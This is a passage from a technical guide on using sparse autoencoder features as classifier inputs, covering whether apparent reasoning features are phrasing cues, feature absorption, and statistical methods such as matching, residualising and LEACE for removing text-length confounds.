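A feature that ignores isolated words may still respond to a phrase or a style. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to look for such patterns in the context-dependent candidates. It received each feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts, with the activation at every token, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. In each round, it wrote five non-reasoning texts that fitted the hypothesis and five paraphrases of reasoning texts.

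Let $M$ be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above $0.5M$, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below $0.05M$. The search ended after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.

Feature 163 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is a typical case. Its strongest examples narrate how someone plans an answer, with phrases such as "Initially, I need to examine the steps". Gemini concluded that the feature responds to a way of phrasing procedures: a purpose ("To reach…"), a sequence word such as "first" or "then", and a verb of necessity such as "need" or "must". Three texts confirmed that this pattern was enough:

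- directions for tourists walking through a jungle to some temple ruins
- advice to hikers on crossing a dangerous mountain pass
- instructions to a company on enforcing its privacy policy

The feature did not activate on paraphrases of the original reasoning that omitted this phrasing. One paraphrase still explained why humour is difficult for AI systems but no longer described the writer's next steps.

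The researchers tested 248 context-dependent features from the main configurations, up to 20 from each, and Gemini classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. For 236 of them, the classification had high confidence. Gemini also classified none of another 126 features from the remaining configurations as genuine. These classifications are not independent of the search, because the same model proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification.

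Three counterexamples also don't show how often a feature fails. If a feature misses 10% of paraphrases, it has an 89% chance of missing at least three of the 50 produced in ten rounds, so even a fairly reliable feature would usually fail a search that ran to the end. But of the 153 features for which the paper reports the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two. A feature that misses 10% of paraphrases would miss at least three of the ten produced in two rounds only 7% of the time, so most of these features probably have a higher miss rate. A builder who repeats the test should record the share of all attempts that succeed, since this can be compared between features.

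In a small steering study on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers tested three top features one at a time, each at twice its maximum activation. Some of the changes were large, although the abstract reports "minimal changes". One feature reduced accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general. Another feature reduced accuracy on competition mathematics from 26.7% to 10.0%. None of the three improved either score. The paper treats steering as supplementary evidence, and without a comparison to random directions of the same size, the results are weak evidence of what the features represent.

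### Whether the standard is too strict

The paper calls a feature genuine only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and remains stable when the text is paraphrased without changing the reasoning.

The second condition depends on what counts as reasoning. The advice to the hikers gives ordered steps towards a goal, which some people would call a plan. If a builder wants to detect step-by-step plans, feature 163 may be a good feature, and the advice is a correct detection.

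The paraphrases are harder to explain away than the hiker example. Another feature was strongly active on a text that worked out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven. It was not active on a paraphrase that did the same subtraction without phrases like "I need to", although a detector of reasoning should be active on both.

Such a miss is less serious if ordinary features also often fail on similar text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The share of new texts that activate the feature is its *sensitivity*. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 clearly interpretable features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Bad imitations don't explain the failures, since human judges rated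 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

So about 6% of interpretable features fail to activate on at least half of the texts that closely resemble their examples. The paraphrase test is harder because it changes the wording, whereas Tian and colleagues let the model keep whatever the examples had in common. A fair comparison would require running the paraphrase test on features whose meaning nobody disputes. If a cooking feature also failed to activate on a recipe that avoided the usual cooking words, the third condition would be too strict to separate cues from concepts.

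The definition also requires a single feature to cover every kind of reasoning. A model might represent deduction, arithmetic and planning with different features, and an SAE probe could combine them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* acknowledges this and limits its conclusion to individual features that contrastive selection finds. That result is still important for people building classifiers, because they usually choose input features by the same method.

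### Why a sparsity penalty can favour a cue

The paper also offers a mathematical reason to expect cue features. It models the activation vector for a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that is the same in every reasoning text, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between reasoning texts, and $b$ is the size of that variation. $g$ is random with mean zero and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions $v_2,\dots,v_k$. All $k$ directions are unit vectors at right angles to each other.

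Suppose an SAE already has a decoder vector for each of these directions. An L1 penalty then leads to the activations $z$ that minimise

$$\Big\|h-\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i v_i\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}|z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each $z_i$ has its own separate minimisation problem. If $x_i$ is the component of $h$ along $v_i$, the solution is

$$z_i=\mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\left(|x_i|-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right)$$

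The penalty shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes those smaller than that. The cue has its whole strength in one component, so it survives as $a-\lambda/2$ if $a$ is large enough. The variation has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, so with enough directions nearly all of its components fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on what remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k}z_i^2\right]\le b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

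where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

For example, let the cue and the variation be equally strong, with $a=b=1$, and let $\lambda=0.4$. The penalty reduces the cue from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared size. The exact formula behind the theorem gives the following for the variation:

| Directions that share the variation | Typical size in each | Squared size that remains |
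|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.2% |

A companion result reaches a similar conclusion for TopK SAEs when $K$ is much smaller than the number of directions.

Some of the model's assumptions favor the SAE, since it starts with exactly the right directions. But the model also ignores how training would shape the decoder, and a real SAE could learn separate features for recurring types of argument instead of one for each abstract direction.

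The most important assumption is that the variation averages to zero, which means that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts have in common. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, the penalty would preserve that direction just as easily as the cue. The theorem therefore shows that SAEs favour stable, low-dimensional signals, but only experiments can show whether reasoning is one. Token position is a low-dimensional signal, because a linear regression can predict its logarithm well from a single direction in the activations.

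### Mixed and absorbed features

An SAE may mix a concept with a cue even if the model represents them separately. One reason is that its L0, the number of features active per token, may be too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this with artificial activations whose correct features they knew. The simplest case had five features, with two active on average, and feature 0 tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE's features for the other four each took on part of feature 0's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. When feature 0 tended *not* to occur with the others, they took on a negative component of its direction.

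Training leads to this mixing because it improves the reconstruction. When an SAE cannot activate a separate feature for everything present, its error is lower if one feature represents several things that usually occur together. In a larger example with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features under the same limit. If burglary requests are typically short in the SAE's training text, its burglary feature could therefore include some information about length.

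Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, SAE probes performed best at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Tian and colleagues also found somewhat higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features.

The second problem is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope feature that is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its decoder vector contains some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of "short".

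The sparsity penalty explains this too. Every occurrence of "short" begins with S, so representing both facts with one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. However, the single features that best identified first letters came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, much sparser than the L0 of 200 that suited probes with several features. A builder who can choose between SAEs should therefore compare them on the task itself.

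Absorption complicates the paraphrase test. If a burglary feature is inactive on a paraphrase about crowbars, it may depend on particular words, or a crowbar feature may have absorbed the concept there. To tell these apart, the builder can check whether any feature active on the paraphrase has a decoder vector that points partly in the direction of a dense probe for burglary. If one does, the SAE has split the concept between features, and a probe may need both.

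### SAEs trained on correlated concepts

An SAE would probably confuse two concepts more often if they were more strongly correlated in its training text. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar that controlled voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, varying how often positive sentiment occurred with scientific subject matter. For each concept, they found the feature that correlated with it most closely.

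The SAEs were less affected by correlation than one might expect. One type, called SpADE, was unaffected up to a correlation of 0.5 and then became worse. Dense probes, included for comparison, followed the same pattern but did better than the SAEs up to a correlation of 0.9. Another type of SAE, trained on the difference between the activations for two sentences, remained stable even when the correlation was complete. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the best design, only a nearly complete correlation is a concern. These results come from small models and artificial sentences with four properties, so they may not apply to ordinary text.

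It also concerns the SAE's training text, not the classifier's labelled examples. Marks's point still applies to those examples, since a probe can rely on the wrong feature even when the SAE has a clean one for each concept.

The same experiments show why steering is a poor test of what a feature detects. Most features predicted only one concept, but steering them affected several. Average selectivity, the effect on the intended concept divided by the combined effects on the others, ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. A feature can follow the right concept in the input and still change unrelated properties of the output, which isn't a problem for a classifier that only reads activations.

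### Changing the length instead of the words

To adapt the injection method to length, the builder makes a text longer or shorter without changing its label and checks whether the feature's activation changes. For example, the builder could add "The weather has been mild this week" after "How do I open a locked door without the key?" Adding "I have locked myself out of my flat" would not work, because it makes the request look innocent and could change the label. To shorten a text, the builder can cut greetings, repetition and asides. Someone should read a sample of the edited texts to check that the labels still apply.

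Activations never depend on later tokens, so adding text at the end cannot change the activations on the original tokens. If the pooled value changes, the cause must be activations on the new tokens or the way pooling handles them. Text added at the beginning moves every original token to a later position, so the builder can compare the feature's activation on the same word before and after the edit.

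| Edit | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text at the end | The feature is inactive there, but its mean falls | Pooling |
| The same neutral text at the end, then at the beginning | The feature is equally active on it in both places | Pooling: extra text adds activations |
| The same neutral text at the end, then at the beginning | The feature is active on it only at the end | Position |
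| Various neutral texts of equal length at the beginning | Activations on the original words change by similar amounts | Position |
| Two sentences joined by "and" in place of the full stop | The pooled value changes | Sentence length, or the full stop itself |
| Full stops replaced by exclamation marks | The pooled value changes | The full stop |

The last two edits both remove full stops and leave the number of tokens roughly the same, but only the first of them makes the sentences longer. A feature that changes after that edit but not after the other probably tracks sentence length.

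The test needs the control that the token-injection study lacked. Besides adding neutral text, the builder can replace an unimportant part of the original with neutral text of the same length. If the feature changes just as much, it is responding to the content of the neutral text. Using several unrelated passages reduces the risk that one of them happens to activate the feature.

Cohen's $d$ shows whether the change is large relative to the spread between texts, but a builder also needs to know how much of the difference between the classes it could explain. If the positives are longer, the builder can pad the negatives until their average length matches and compute

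$$\frac{\mathrm{mean}(z_i^{\mathrm{padded}}\mid y=0)-\mathrm{mean}(z_i\mid y=0)}{\mathrm{mean}(z_i\mid y=1)-\mathrm{mean}(z_i\mid y=0)}$$

where $z_i$ is the pooled value of feature $i$. A result near 1 means that padding alone raises the feature in negatives to its usual level in positives, so length could account for nearly the whole difference. A result near 0 means that padding has little effect. Naturally long texts usually contain more relevant material than padded ones, so a low value doesn't rule out an effect of length. Trimming the positives to the length of the negatives provides a second estimate, and if the two disagree, the feature probably responds to what the longer texts contain as well as to how long they are.

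## Removing length through the data, the pooling or a regression

A builder who knows that length affects a feature can change the choice of texts, the pooling, or the pooled values. All the repairs below need a nuisance property that the builder can measure, and token count is one of the easiest. Some repairs break the link between length and the label, so that length doesn't help the probe predict the label, while others stop the features from changing with length.

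The following example is our own, and its rates are assumptions. There are 500 positives, of which 80% are long, and 500 negatives, of which 20% are long. The feature responds to the concept, but max pooling also makes it active more often in long texts:

| | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives | active in 18% of 400 | active in 45% of 100 |
| Positives | active in 38% of 100 | active in 65% of 400 |

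The concept raises the feature's activation rate by 20 percentage points at either length. But the feature is active in 59.6% of all positives and 23.4% of all negatives, a gap of 36.2 points. The other 16.2 points are due to length.

### Matching and reweighting

Matching keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives at each length. In the example, the builder keeps the 100 long negatives and the 100 short positives, then draws 100 of the long positives and 100 of the short negatives at random. Length no longer predicts the label in these 400 texts, and the feature's gap falls to 20 points. If the builder matches the texts before selecting features, a feature that responds only to length has no gap, so contrastive selection will usually not select it.

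This discards 600 texts. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same problem in predicting people's strength from brain data. Matching men and women on strength removes much of the data at the high and low ends, which reduces statistical power and narrows the range on which the model trains. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) adds that this kind of selection can inflate test results if it removes the cases hardest to classify.

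Reweighting keeps every text but changes how much each one counts. The weight is

$$\omega=\frac{P(\text{length})}{P(\text{length}\mid\text{label})}$$

which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for long positives and short negatives, and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the two rarer groups. The builder uses these weights in both the feature selection and the regression. The feature's gap is again 20 points. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

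$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \omega_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \omega_j^2}$$

which is 640 here, compared with the 400 texts that remain after matching. If 95% of positives and 5% of negatives were long, the effective sample size would fall to 190, and 50 unusual texts would carry half of the total weight. Reweighting is therefore a good first choice when the rare groups are reasonably large. When they are tiny, it is better to collect more texts for them.

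Exact token counts leave too few texts at each length to match directly. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, propose an algorithm for continuous properties that repeatedly discards cases at random. The chance of discarding a case with label $y$ and length $\ell$ is proportional to

$$\frac{p(y,\ell)}{p(y)\,p(\ell)}$$

so the algorithm favours discarding combinations that are more common than they would be if label and length were independent. At the start of our example, the ratio is 1.6 for a long positive and 0.4 for a short one. Chyzhyk and colleagues use the algorithm to build test sets, but it could balance a training set too. They warn that when the two properties are very strongly related, it may choose the same subset every time.

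Matching and reweighting don't change the feature itself, which is still active in 45% of long negatives and only 18% of short ones. A probe that relies on it will produce more false positives on long texts, even though length no longer predicts the label in its training data.

### Cutting every text to the same length

Scher's experiment on AI-written abstracts avoided this problem by cutting every text to 49 tokens. The builder chooses a length no longer than the shortest text, pools over that many tokens from the start of each text, and applies the same limit to new texts. Every token position then occurs equally often in both classes, and the builder doesn't need to run the model again.

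An upper limit on tokens does not by itself make texts equally long. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* averages features over at most 64 tokens, so any texts shorter than that can still differ in length. Truncation also leaves differences in sentence length, and the opening of a text may still show what kind of text it is.

The main drawback of truncation is that it discards any evidence after the cut. If a user writes a harmless introduction before a dangerous request, the classifier may never process the request. The builder could instead score successive windows of equal length and take the highest score, but a longer text has more windows, which give more chances of a false alarm. Truncation works best when the concept usually appears early or runs through the whole text, as a writing style does.

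### Changing the pooling

If the pooling introduces the length effect, a different pooling method may be enough to remove it, such as the mean for a feature that is active at a steady rate. To make the maximum comparable across texts, the builder can sample the same number of random tokens from each text, such as 20, take their maximum, and average the maximums over many samples. An irrelevant feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens then has the same expected value in texts of 20 and 60 tokens.

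Sampling tokens dilutes rare evidence, much as averaging does. If only one token in a 60-token text activates the feature, a sample of 20 tokens has a one-in-three chance of including it. Features that track position still correlate with length, because some sampled tokens come from later positions in longer texts.

### Residualising without removing the concept

Residualising corrects the pooled values and keeps all the texts. Chyzhyk and colleagues describe the usual procedure: fit a regression that predicts each feature from the nuisance property, then subtract the prediction. If $z_i$ is the pooled value of feature $i$, $\ell$ is the text's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length, the corrected value is

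$$z_i' = z_i-\hat b_i\,(\ell-\bar\ell)$$

where $\hat b_i$ is the slope from the regression. The result has no linear correlation with length in the data used for the fit.

When length also correlates with the label, this can remove part of the concept. In our example, the feature is active in 61% of all long texts and 22% of all short ones, so a regression on length alone gives a slope of 39 points. The share of long texts is 0.6 higher among positives than among negatives. The correction therefore reduces the class gap to

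$$36.2-0.6\times 39=12.8$$

instead of the 20 points that the concept adds. The slope is too steep because long texts are mostly positive, so the regression attributes some of the concept's effect to length:

$$39 = 27+0.6\times 20$$

Length accounts for only the 27 points. Classes and lengths are balanced in the example, so 0.6 is also the correlation between length and label. The correction multiplies the concept's 20 points by $1-0.6^2=0.64$, leaving 12.8. With a correlation of 0.9, only 3.8 points would remain.

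The builder can avoid this loss by estimating the effect of length within each class. Among negatives, the difference between long and short texts is $45-18=27$ points, and among positives it is $65-38=27$. The gap after correction is then

$$36.2-0.6\times 27=20$$

The builder fits one regression on both length and label but subtracts only the length part. The builder needs labels to estimate the slope, but can correct a new text without knowing its label. If the slopes differ between classes, the slope among negatives is usually safer to use, because longer positives may contain more of the concept.

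The two corrections also give different results when the relation between length and label changes. The table shows the class gap, in percentage points, when the builder applies the same corrections to new datasets.

| Long positives / long negatives | Uncorrected | Regression on length alone | Length effect within class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 36.2 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 50% / 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
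| 20% / 80% | 3.8 | 27.2 | 20 |

After the regression on length alone, the feature still depends on length, but in the opposite direction. Within each class, it averages 12 points lower in long texts than in short ones. The within-class correction removes this difference. The builder should check the result within each class, as in the earlier search for features that follow length.

Residualising within classes is a good choice when matching would discard too many texts, but it needs both short and long texts in at least one class. If every positive is long and every negative is short, no regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of class without further assumptions.

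### When a straight line is not enough

The example has only two lengths, so a single slope fits it perfectly. Real texts have many different lengths, and the effect of length on a max-pooled feature is a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The table shows our own calculation for a feature active on 1% of tokens, in a dataset with equal numbers of texts at three lengths.

| Tokens | Chance that the feature is active | Straight-line prediction | Remaining difference |
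|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 33.5% | −15.3 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 45.0% | +18.4 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | 102.4% | −3.1 points |

The corrected feature has no linear correlation with length, but its average is 34 points higher in the medium texts than in the short ones. If most positives had about 100 tokens and most negatives had 20, the feature would still separate them by length.

Regressing on the logarithm of the token count reduces the largest remaining difference to 3 points here. Giving each length band its own average works for any curve but leaves the variation within bands. Chyzhyk and colleagues also mention polynomials and flexible models such as random forests, but warn that an overly flexible model can fit chance variation and remove some of the signal of interest.

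### Fitting the correction on the training texts

As with feature selection, the builder has to estimate the slopes anew in each fold from the training texts alone, then apply them unchanged to the test texts. Otherwise the corrected training data depend on the test data, which Chyzhyk and colleagues say can bias the result. The within-class version would also use the test labels. A deployed classifier has to use saved slopes too, because it receives new texts one at a time and without labels.

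*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* predicts a person's sex from brain scans and compares two ways of correcting for brain size and age. Fitting the correction inside each fold gave estimates closer to the performance on new data than fitting it on the whole dataset. Putting the features on a common scale before the correction rather than after it made no difference. *Family lexicon* uses language models to predict brain activity for familiar people and places. It removes the effect of name length from the brain data with a regression fitted on the training names in each fold.

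Even a correctly fitted regression can put length into the features. Suppose an uncorrected feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. After the within-class correction from our example, with short texts as the baseline, an inactive feature is 0 in a short text and −0.27 in a long one. A decision tree can recover the length exactly by checking whether the value is below zero. Binarising at zero after the correction would not help, because it would restore the original 0s and 1s.

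Hamdan and colleagues call this *confound-leakage*. They used the label itself as the nuisance property and regressed it out of the features, which should have made prediction harder. Instead, the AUC of a small decision tree on data about bank customers rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled every feature, so that none carried information about the label, regressing out the label still raised the tree's AUC from 0.52 to 0.98. Performance also improved on eight of ten benchmark datasets with decision trees and on seven with random forests, which combine many trees.

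The leak can also occur with ordinary nuisance properties. In a study that used speech to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), regressing out a depression score raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.71 to 0.91. With shuffled features, the corrected data still gave an AUC of 0.84, so most of the apparent performance could have come from the depression score.

SAE features are particularly prone to leakage because they are mostly zero and their nonzero values are skewed. Hamdan and colleagues found leakage in skewed features and in features with few distinct values, and they found more when there were many features. They think linear models are unlikely to exploit the small differences involved, which is a good reason to keep logistic regression after residualising. A builder who wants to use a tree or a neural network should first test for leakage by shuffling the features,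 applying the correction and retraining. A result above chance is a sign of leakage, but leakage is still possible if the result is at chance.

### Length as an input

The builder can also give the probe length as a separate input during training and set it to the same value for every text at prediction. The model is

$$P(y=1\mid z,\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+\gamma \ell+b)}}$$

and at prediction a constant $\ell_0$ replaces $\ell$. *Confounds in neuroimaging* objects that adding a nuisance property as an input is counterproductive, because it gives the model exactly the information it should not use. Fixing the input at prediction answers part of this objection. During training, the length term can account for the relation between length and label, so a feature that only tracks length adds nothing and should get a weight near zero. The builder should exempt $\gamma$ from the regression's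 penalty, since the penalty might otherwise shift weight from length to the features that track it.

A well-known use of this method is in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a chat model's answer is better than a baseline answer. The judge tends to favour longer answers. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the corrected version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the chat model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred at equal length. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

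This is good evidence that the method can correct an average score for a chat model. It is weaker for a classifier, which has to judge individual texts, because fixing the length input does not remove length from the other features. In our example, the feature being active multiplies the odds that a text is positive by 2.1 in short texts (0.38/0.18), but only by 1.4 in long ones (0.65/0.45). With length fixed, the probe treats both cases alike and so overestimates the evidence in long texts. The method is therefore best for keeping pure length features out of the probe. For a feature that responds to both length and the concept, the builder also needs to residualise or truncate.

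The method also needs short and long texts in both classes. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes a similar point about AlpacaEval, which needs both short and long answers from every chat model but does not check for them. If either is missing, the regression has to extrapolate. The paper suggests prompting the models for shorter or longer answers, and someone building a classifier could add missing short or long texts to the training set in the same way.

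### Linear concept erasure

*Linear concept erasure* changes a whole vector of features so that no linear model can use it to predict a nuisance property. The standard method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from *LEACE* (2023). Its guarantee is that on the erased data, no linear predictor of the property has a lower expected loss than a predictor that ignores the features and always gives the same answer. For a property with categories, such as short and long, this holds for every convex loss, including the usual loss of logistic regression. It is equivalent to two simpler conditions:

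- Every feature has the same average in every category.
- Every feature has zero covariance with every category.

For an exact token count, the guarantee covers only squared-error loss, so a builder who wants the stronger version should use length bands.

Many transformations satisfy these conditions, and LEACE is the one that changes the features least, measured by the average squared distance. For a vector $z$ of pooled features, it computes

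$$r(z)=z-W^{+}P\,W\,(z-\mathbb{E}[z])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $P$ picks out the directions in which the rescaled features covary with length, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With only two length groups, the formula simplifies to

$$r(z)=z-\frac{\hat\ell(z)-\bar\ell}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\ell)}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,\ell)$$

where $\hat\ell(z)$ is the best linear prediction of the length group from all the features. LEACE thus estimates length from the features and subtracts the part of each feature that goes with the estimate. This is useful when the builder can label a nuisance property in the training data but not in new texts. Token count is always available, so residualising is usually simpler.

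Erasure also destroys much of what makes SAE features attractive. Suppose a feature for locks has a covariance of 0.1 with length, the variance of the length estimate is 0.2, and some text's estimate is 0.4 above average. Even if the text contains no locks, the feature's value changes from 0 to

$$0-\frac{0.4}{0.2}\times 0.1=-0.2$$

The same happens to every inactive feature that covaries with length, so a vector of mostly zeros gains small positive and negative values. The feature names also become unreliable, because the value for locks now depends partly on punctuation and anything else that contributes to the length estimate. In the document embeddings of Jiang and colleagues, users can keep only the features relevant to a query, such as those about tone. After erasure, those features would partly depend on the ones the user had left out. Residualising also replaces zeros, but each new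 value depends only on the original feature and the text's length, so readers can still interpret it.

*LEACE* tests the method on dense embeddings of short biographies, with gender as the property to erase and profession as the label. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the difference to 0.158. Someone who erases length from SAE features would normally train a new probe on them, so 0.158 is the more relevant figure.

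When the property and the label are related, erasure causes the same overcorrection as a regression on length alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the property's groups then cannot have equal averages both in the whole dataset and within each class, unless the classes also have equal averages. The paper's alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the groups' averages within each class. It needs labels for fitting but not for new data.

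They compared the methods on dense embeddings of chest X-rays. The label was a collapsed lung, and the nuisance property was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without one. The table gives AUCs on held-out patients.

| Classifier | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
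| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, better of linear and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of LEACE's loss in diagnostic performance and hid the tube about equally well. After LEACE, the linear classifier was worse at recognising a collapsed lung in patients with a tube than in those without one, although the reverse had been true before. In our example, long positives are likewise harder to recognise than short ones after a regression on length alone. Residualising on the overall difference between images with and without a tube, which He and colleagues also tested, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the embedding model.

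TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends on how strongly the property and the label are related. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, it clearly helped only in the third of pairs with the strongest association, and it was very slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest. Over all pairs, the reduction in the main type of loss was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

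Neither method guarantees much on new data when there are many features and few texts. He et al. show that the squared error left after erasure grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. With 16,384 SAE features and 2,000 texts, a linear model could fit the training lengths perfectly by chance, so a builder should select features before erasing length.

The result of erasure can be hard to interpret, as *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) shows. The study trained dense probes to recognise claims with specious methodology, which were shorter than plausible claims in all three subject areas. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.81. After the researchers removed a "length direction" from the activations, the probe's average AUC on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79. They conclude that the activations contain substantial information beyond length, which is plausible. But the fall of 0.13 doesn't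 measure how much the original probe relied on length, because the removal probably took some of the concept with it and may have left some information about length behind. The researchers found the direction with a regression that predicts length from the activations. By the theorem in *LEACE*, removing the regression's weight vector removes all linear information about length only if the covariance between the activations and length points in the same direction.

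### Selecting features that carry the confounder

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) uses SAE features to stand in for an unmeasured property, whereas the methods so far correct for one that the builder has measured directly. The paper aims to estimate causal effects, such as whether reading on a phone instead of a computer changes how often people share an article. An article's topic may affect both which device people choose and how often they share the article, so a fair comparison has to adjust for topic.

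They first convert each text into a single embedding and train an SAE with 128 features on the embeddings, 32 of them active per text. They then look for a small set of features $X^*$ that contains everything the SAE features $X$ reveal about the treatment $T$ (here, the device):

$$T \perp X\setminus X^{*} \mid X^{*}$$

This means that once $X^*$ is known, the remaining features do not help predict the treatment. The procedure is:

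1. Split the texts into 70% for selection and 30% for testing.
2. On the first part, predict the treatment with an L1-regularised logistic regression. Start with a penalty so strong that it selects no features, then relax it gradually.
3. On the second part, use a likelihood-ratio test to compare a regression on the selected features with one on all 128.
4. If the full set is significantly better at the 5% level, return to step 2 and select more features. Otherwise stop.

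The selected features are then used in one of two standard methods. *Coarsened exact matching* divides each feature's values into a few ranges and compares treated and untreated texts in the same range on every feature. *Double machine learning* fits one model to predict the treatment and another to predict the outcome, then combines them.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 18,331 newsgroup posts and 62,007 European Union laws. They used real texts and topics but simulated the treatment and the outcome so that they knew the true effect, which was 2. The table gives the average error with matching over 100 simulations, and the share of treated texts that had a match.

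| Topic that confounds the effect | Error without adjustment | All 128 features: error | Texts kept | Selected features: error | Texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.031 | 15% |
| Religion | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.4% | 0.039 | 82% |
| Computing, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.021 | 0.3% | 0.027 | 4.8% |
| Five legal topics | 0.286 | 0.034 | 0.3% | 0.031 | 0.4% |

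Matching on SAE features removed more than half of the error in every case, and on the newsgroup posts it did better than an earlier method based on topic models. On the laws, the earlier method had a similar error of 0.034 and kept 21% of the treated texts. Selection let matching keep many more newsgroup posts, but it increased the error for religion more than sixfold. It also made the 95% confidence intervals less reliable on all three newsgroup tasks. They contained the true effect in 65% to 77% of simulations, down from 91% to 95%.

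The intervals from double machine learning never contained the true effect for any representation. Adjusting for the original dense embeddings gave larger errors than not adjusting (0.187 against 0.153 for computing).

The selected sets were unstable, ranging from 22 to 109 features in the task with three topic groups. Zhong and colleagues found the frequently selected features highly relevant to the true topics, and many were, such as one for Bible references. But with computing as the confounder, a feature for the phrase "same problem" was among the most frequent, selected in 97 of 100 simulations. The test selects features that help predict the treatment, but it cannot show whether they respond to the topic or to a phrase that accompanies it.

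A builder could apply the procedure to a classifier by replacing the treatment with a nuisance property, such as whether a text is long, and running the selection within each class. The selected features would be candidates for residualising. The test requires far more texts than features, so it would not work on a full dictionary of 16,384 features. A non-significant result may just mean that there were too few texts to detect the remaining dependence.

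The matching results are also a reason not to balance everything at once. When all 128 features were used, fewer than one in 200 treated texts had a match. Matching only on length, sentence length and one or two formatting measures will keep far more of the data.

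## Deleting or penalising unwanted features

Matching, residualising and concept erasure all require the builder to first suspect a nuisance property, such as academic formatting, and measure it. When the inputs are SAE features, a person can instead read the features' names, decide which are irrelevant to the task, and delete them or penalise the classifier for using them. This can catch a nuisance property that nobody had thought of, provided the names are accurate.

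### Letting a person choose the features

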